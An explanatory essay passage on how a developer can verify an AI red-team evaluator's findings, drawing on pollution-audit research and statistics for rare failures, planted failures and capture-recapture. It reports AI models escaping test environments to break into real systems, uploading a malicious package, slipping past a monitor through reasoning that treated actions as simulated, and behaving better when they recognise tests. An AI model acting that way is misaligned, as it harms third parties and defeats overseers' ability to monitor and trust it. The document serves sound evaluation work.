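"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for suspended particulates, but back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

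Factories under the new rules also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audits, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very high readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although other measurements at those factories suggest the high readings were genuine.

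The experiment can't show how much the back-checks contributed, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. For example, an auditor caught by a back-check might still profit from a reputation for leniency if auditors weren't randomly assigned. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

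The evidence on the separate effects is suggestive but doesn't come from randomised comparisons. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. At factories under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if a college had recently back-checked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that their other clients could be back-checked too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and they found no such effect at factories under the new system. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that checking 20 percent of an evaluator's findings makes it honest.

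### When the commissioner is the one with a bias

In Gujarat, the regulator wanted accurate readings, but the factories did not. A developer that commissions a red team is in the factories' position, since it pays the evaluator and may lose money if the findings are true. If it checks the findings itself, it also takes on the rechecking that the colleges did in Gujarat. Its checks may deter the evaluator from padding the findings, but they don't deter the evaluator from softening them to please the developer.

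The developer's own checks may also be biased. Suppose a true failure would delay a release and, like the chatbot's disclosure of an address, appears in 15 percent of runs. Five reruns would miss it 44 percent of the time. If the failure does appear, a manager worried about the delay may ask for another five reruns, and then five more, and treat the first clean set as the answer. The chance of getting at least one clean set in three tries is 83 percent. If the developer counted all 15 reruns together, the chance of seeing no failure would be 9 percent. This bias can arise without anyone lying, because each request for another test can sound reasonable.

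The easiest remedy is to write down the number of reruns and the scoring rule beforehand, keep every result, and use the same plan for convenient and inconvenient findings. An outsider can then see whether the developer stopped early or discarded a set of results. This doesn't help if the developer's staff judge ambiguous outputs leniently, so people with no stake in the release should do the scoring.

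Payment terms can also reduce an evaluator's incentive to misreport. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to companies that develop advanced AI. The signers want evaluators to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings, keep full editorial control, and have no other significant business with the developer. A flat fee removes the reason to pad a report, but an evaluator that wants a second contract may still soften its results. The signers therefore also want evaluators to have funding they can rely on even after unflattering conclusions, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

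A central fund that assigns evaluators, as in Gujarat, would do more to make them independent of the developer, which could neither choose a lenient evaluator nor dismiss a strict one. An outside body would have to hold the money and make the assignments. In every existing market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. They also suggest multi-year assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit evaluators that have to understand a developer's internal systems.

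An accuracy bonus is riskier for red-teaming than it was for pollution audits. In Gujarat, independent colleges took the comparison readings with standard equipment. A developer that based the bonus on its own re-verification would be paying the evaluator to agree with the developer.

A third party could do the checking instead. It would receive the final list of findings, draw the sample, run the tests with access to the model and its logs, and send the results to the evaluator and the developer's board at the same time. This costs more than an internal check and gives another organisation access to sensitive material. The developer shouldn't be able to choose and replace the checker, or the checker would have the same reason to please it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could protect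 AI companies more than the public. Even a well-designed system needs monitoring, because back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors they check, as Duflo and colleagues caution.

For most findings, a developer can do the checks itself under a fixed plan and have a third party repeat a random few. If a finding could hold back a release and the developer wants to dismiss it, the third party should check it directly, because the developer has the strongest motive to get such findings wrong.

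## What can a commissioner verify about the failures not found?

Checking every finding in a report shows whether the reported failures are real, but not how many the evaluator missed. An evaluator that reports five true findings and overlooks fifty others would pass every sampling plan described so far.

A report that testing found no failures is even harder to check because it contains no finding to rerun. Repeating the whole test may add little. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, a second set of 500 attempts has a 95 percent chance of finding no failures either. The commissioner has to find out how likely the test was to expose a failure if one existed.

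In August 2026, METR (2026) reported that an "initial scan" of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update. To judge such a result, an outsider needs to know which runs the scan covered and how reliably it would have detected a hack.

### What zero failures can prove

The formula for reruns also gives the highest failure rate, p, that is still compatible with n clean, independent trials at 95 percent confidence:

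p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians have used this formula in medicine since the 1980s. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. No failures in 520 trials gives an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the failure rate. If users made 10,000 similar requests a day, a rate at that limit would mean about 57 failures a day.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the commissioner is deciding whether the model fails at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 percent, 520 clean trials are about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If the higher rate is 0.1 percent, they are only 1.3 times as likely.

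| Higher failure rate | Chance that 520 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. For failures rarer than about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not double the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, since the true rates are mostly unmeasured. The practical ceiling is much lower for agents, because 100,000 long runs at the $500 each assumed earlier would cost $50 million.

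The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the judge recognises failures when they appear. Groups of similar prompts reduce the evidence through the design effect. The test prompts must also resemble the requests the model will receive, or the limit applies only to the test. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. There seems to be no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

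A report with few or no failures also needs to make clear what was counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which listed harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, but the report didn't give the number of harmful answers out of the 1,640, so a reader couldn't calculate the rate per answer.

### When an expert attacks and finds nothing

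An expert's adaptive campaign counts as only one trial, because one wrong idea early on can spoil every prompt that builds on it. One campaign that finds no failures therefore shows only that a campaign of that kind has less than a 95 percent chance of finding one. Ten campaigns without a finding would lower that limit to 26 percent, if different people ran each one from scratch without sharing notes.

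A single campaign can still be good evidence if it separates acceptable models from unsafe ones. Suppose an expert would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. A failed attack is then nine times as likely against the acceptable model. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts that elicit failures in 0.1 percent of trials on an unsafe model, and half as often on an acceptable one, would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to provide equally strong evidence. But if the expert breaks acceptable models 85 percent of the time, a failed attack is only 1.5 times as likely against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one.

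The 90, 10 and 85 percent figures are illustrative. To measure the first, the evaluator must run the same campaign on a positive control, a model already known to have the weakness. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often a test catches them. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

Anthropic published an example of a positive control in September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of that attack. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. The variant's result makes the clean results more informative, because a model with the same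 tendency would have less than a 1 percent chance of producing ten clean runs in a row. Clean runs are less informative about a model that has a weaker tendency or recognises the simulation.

### Planting failures for the evaluator to find

A commissioner can test an evaluator's thoroughness by planting failures before the work begins. A developer could fine-tune a copy of its model to give in to one kind of request, or turn off a filter for one topic. A company that only rents a model could plant a password where its agent shouldn't look. The evaluator should know that the target contains planted failures but not how many or where.

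Suppose the commissioner plants 20 failures and the evaluator finds 14. The estimated detection rate for such failures is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 46 to 88 percent. If the evaluator also reported 35 real failures of the same kinds, the model probably has about 35/0.70, or 50, so the evaluator missed about 15. The ends of the interval put the number missed between 5 and 42, and the range would be wider if it also allowed for chance in how many real failures the evaluator found.

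The detection rate also helps a commissioner interpret a clean result. If the evaluator finds 14 planted failures but no real ones, and misses are independent, it would have missed a single real failure 30 percent of the time and all of three real failures less than 3 percent of the time. If its true detection rate is only 46 percent, the chance of missing all three rises to 16 percent.

These estimates are valid only if the planted failures are about as hard to find as the real ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, Claude Opus 4.6 found every reference flaw in ten of 17 categories, including SQL injection, but none in four others and only 8 percent of the flaws involving resource limits. A commissioner that planted only SQL injections would have measured a detection rate of 100 percent. Snyk used its own commercial scanner to define the reference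 flaws, so some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as a flaw.

Planting too many failures in one place can also distort the result. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94 percent of the flaws when each C file contained one, and 46 percent when each contained nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, describes the same effect in a benchmark of 20,000 files. Both studies tested AI models reading code, and human testers may behave differently. An evaluator that uses AI to search could find several planted failures and then miss real ones, so the commissioner should spread the planted failures over several copies or tasks.

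### Comparing two teams

If two teams test the same model without sharing results, the overlap between their findings gives another estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose team A finds 60 failures and team B finds 40, of which 15 are on both lists. B found 15 of A's 60, or 25 percent. If B was equally likely to find any other failure, its 40 findings are about 25 percent of the total:

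60 × 40 / 15 = 160 failures

Together the teams found 85 different failures (60 + 40 − 15), which leaves about 75 that neither found. A version of the formula that corrects for small counts gives a total of about 155, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 105 to 205. The teams may therefore have missed between about 20 and 120 failures.

Invalid findings inflate the estimate because two teams seldom invent the same false claim, so the commissioner should remove them first. If 6 of A's findings and 4 of B's are invalid, and none of these is shared, removing them lowers the estimate from 160 to 54 × 36 / 15, or about 130. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked mathematics project, warns of the same problem with false matches between a name and the result it refers to. It also notes that the estimate is too high when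 an item on one list is less likely to be on the other. This would happen if team A concentrated on cyber attacks and team B on privacy.

More often, the teams will have too much in common. Suppose the model has 160 failures, but both teams start from the same published collection of attacks and share 30 findings instead of 15. The estimated total is then 60 × 40 / 30, or 80. Together the teams have found 70 different failures, so they appear to have missed only 10 when they have actually missed 90. The estimate is also too low if some failures are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, even if the teams never use the same tools.

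Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how serious this bias can be. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions, so the true number of actions was known (316 to 353 per run), and interrupted the software that collected their logs. Estimates from comparing two logs that lost records in the same interruptions were 54 actions too low on average, and their 95 percent intervals included the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system on which the agents had worked, raised this to 269 of 277. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them all as misses would give 269 of 300.

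A commissioner can't tell from an estimate alone whether it is biased. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the interval contained the true value only 19 percent of the time but was barely wider than when the method worked. The commissioner therefore has to examine the teams' methods to judge whether the teams are different enough. It would learn more from pairing an automated search with human experts than from hiring two teams that use the same software.

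The commissioner also has to decide when two findings are the same failure, which is harder for red-team findings than for log entries with ID numbers. If it counted only identical prompts as matches, the overlap might fall from 15 to 5, and the estimated total would rise to 480. A workable rule is to treat two findings as the same if one fix should remove both. The commissioner can use the same rule to merge duplicates within each team's list before counting.

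### Rereading what the evaluator marked clean

An evaluator may also trigger a failure and not notice it. To estimate how often that happens, the commissioner can have someone else read a random sample of the transcripts the evaluator marked clean.

Suppose an evaluator reports 100 failures in 5,000 transcripts and marks the other 4,900 clean. The commissioner rereads 300 of those 4,900 and finds three failures. That suggests the evaluator overlooked about 49 failures in all, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 142. If the estimate of 49 is right, the evaluator recognised only about two-thirds of the failures its tests produced. If the commissioner instead finds no failures in the 300, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the transcripts marked clean contain one, which still allows up to 48 transcripts with overlooked failures.

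If the second reader recognises only 80 percent of failures, that limit rises to about 61. The commissioner can measure the reader's accuracy on cases whose correct labels are known, as with any judge. Rereading can't reveal anything about attacks the evaluator never tried, so it complements planted failures and a second team.

If only one transcript contains a grave failure, these 300 randomly chosen transcripts have just a 6 percent chance of including it. An automated scan of every transcript, followed by a closer reading of whatever it flags, is more likely to find it. The commissioner should still read a random sample of the transcripts the scan didn't flag, to learn what it misses.

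### The incident that was missing from the list

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first review, which started on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left them connected.

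Random sampling would have been impractical for failures this rare. A reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts, or 39 percent of the total, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the six runs.

The list of transcripts to check was incomplete. Anthropic had meant to scan every run in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose the incidents quickly, it relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. That incident was not in the 141,006 transcripts on the list, so even a flawless reading of them would have missed it.

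Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, with signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

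Finding the four incidents again is a small test of the scan on known failures, but four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47 percent. The test may also have been easy, because all four incidents happened in environments built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the scan. The result is good evidence that there were not many more incidents of the same kind, but weaker evidence about harmful actions that leave different traces, because the second stage read only transcripts with signs of internet access.

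A commissioner should therefore establish what belongs on the list before it draws any sample. It should count the runs from a source that the evaluator doesn't control, such as the developer's server logs or billing records, and compare that number with the transcripts it received. As Theodoro points out, proving that nobody altered a log doesn't prove that the log is complete, because a line that was never written leaves no gap. It should also be wary of lists that depend on an assumption under test, because a search limited to environments already under suspicion will miss faults in the others.

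The same investigation shows that which parts of a transcript a reviewer reads can matter as much as how many transcripts it reads. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. In another incident, however, the monitor detected the harm only because the model's reasoning mentioned it. A second reader should therefore judge the actions alone first, and then read the reasoning.

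### When the model recognises the test

All of these checks assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of models recognising a test had risen from 1 or 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent for experimental models. Hobbhahn also found that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers reduced this awareness and less common when they increased it. A clean result may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test.

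Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the runs it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests, and it classifies 99 percent of test runs correctly. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.05 percent, so there is a 77 percent chance that 520 trials will all be clean. The evaluator would then report an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the failure rate, although the rate in real use is almost nine times that. If the commissioner repeats the test under the same conditions, it will probably get another clean result and become more confident in an upper limit that is too low.

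Planted failures don't solve this problem unless the model hides them too. A copy trained to fail openly will also fail in a test, so the evaluator's detection rate will be higher for planted failures than for failures that appear only in real use. Reducing the model's awareness that it is being tested and running the test again is a more direct check, but it usually requires access to the model's internals. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need such access for this reason.

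A rerun also can't reveal a failure that depends on a situation nobody has tested. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Testing the wrong version can also miss failures. Apollo Research argues in a September 2026 post that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it works as an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports it.

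Experience from real use can fill part of the gap. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January break-in by an early version of the same model had already happened by then, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The break-in took place in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. However, the two organisations that Anthropic reached after its first review hadn't noticed the intrusions either. A commissioner reassured by a release without known incidents should ask who was watching for them and what they could have seen.
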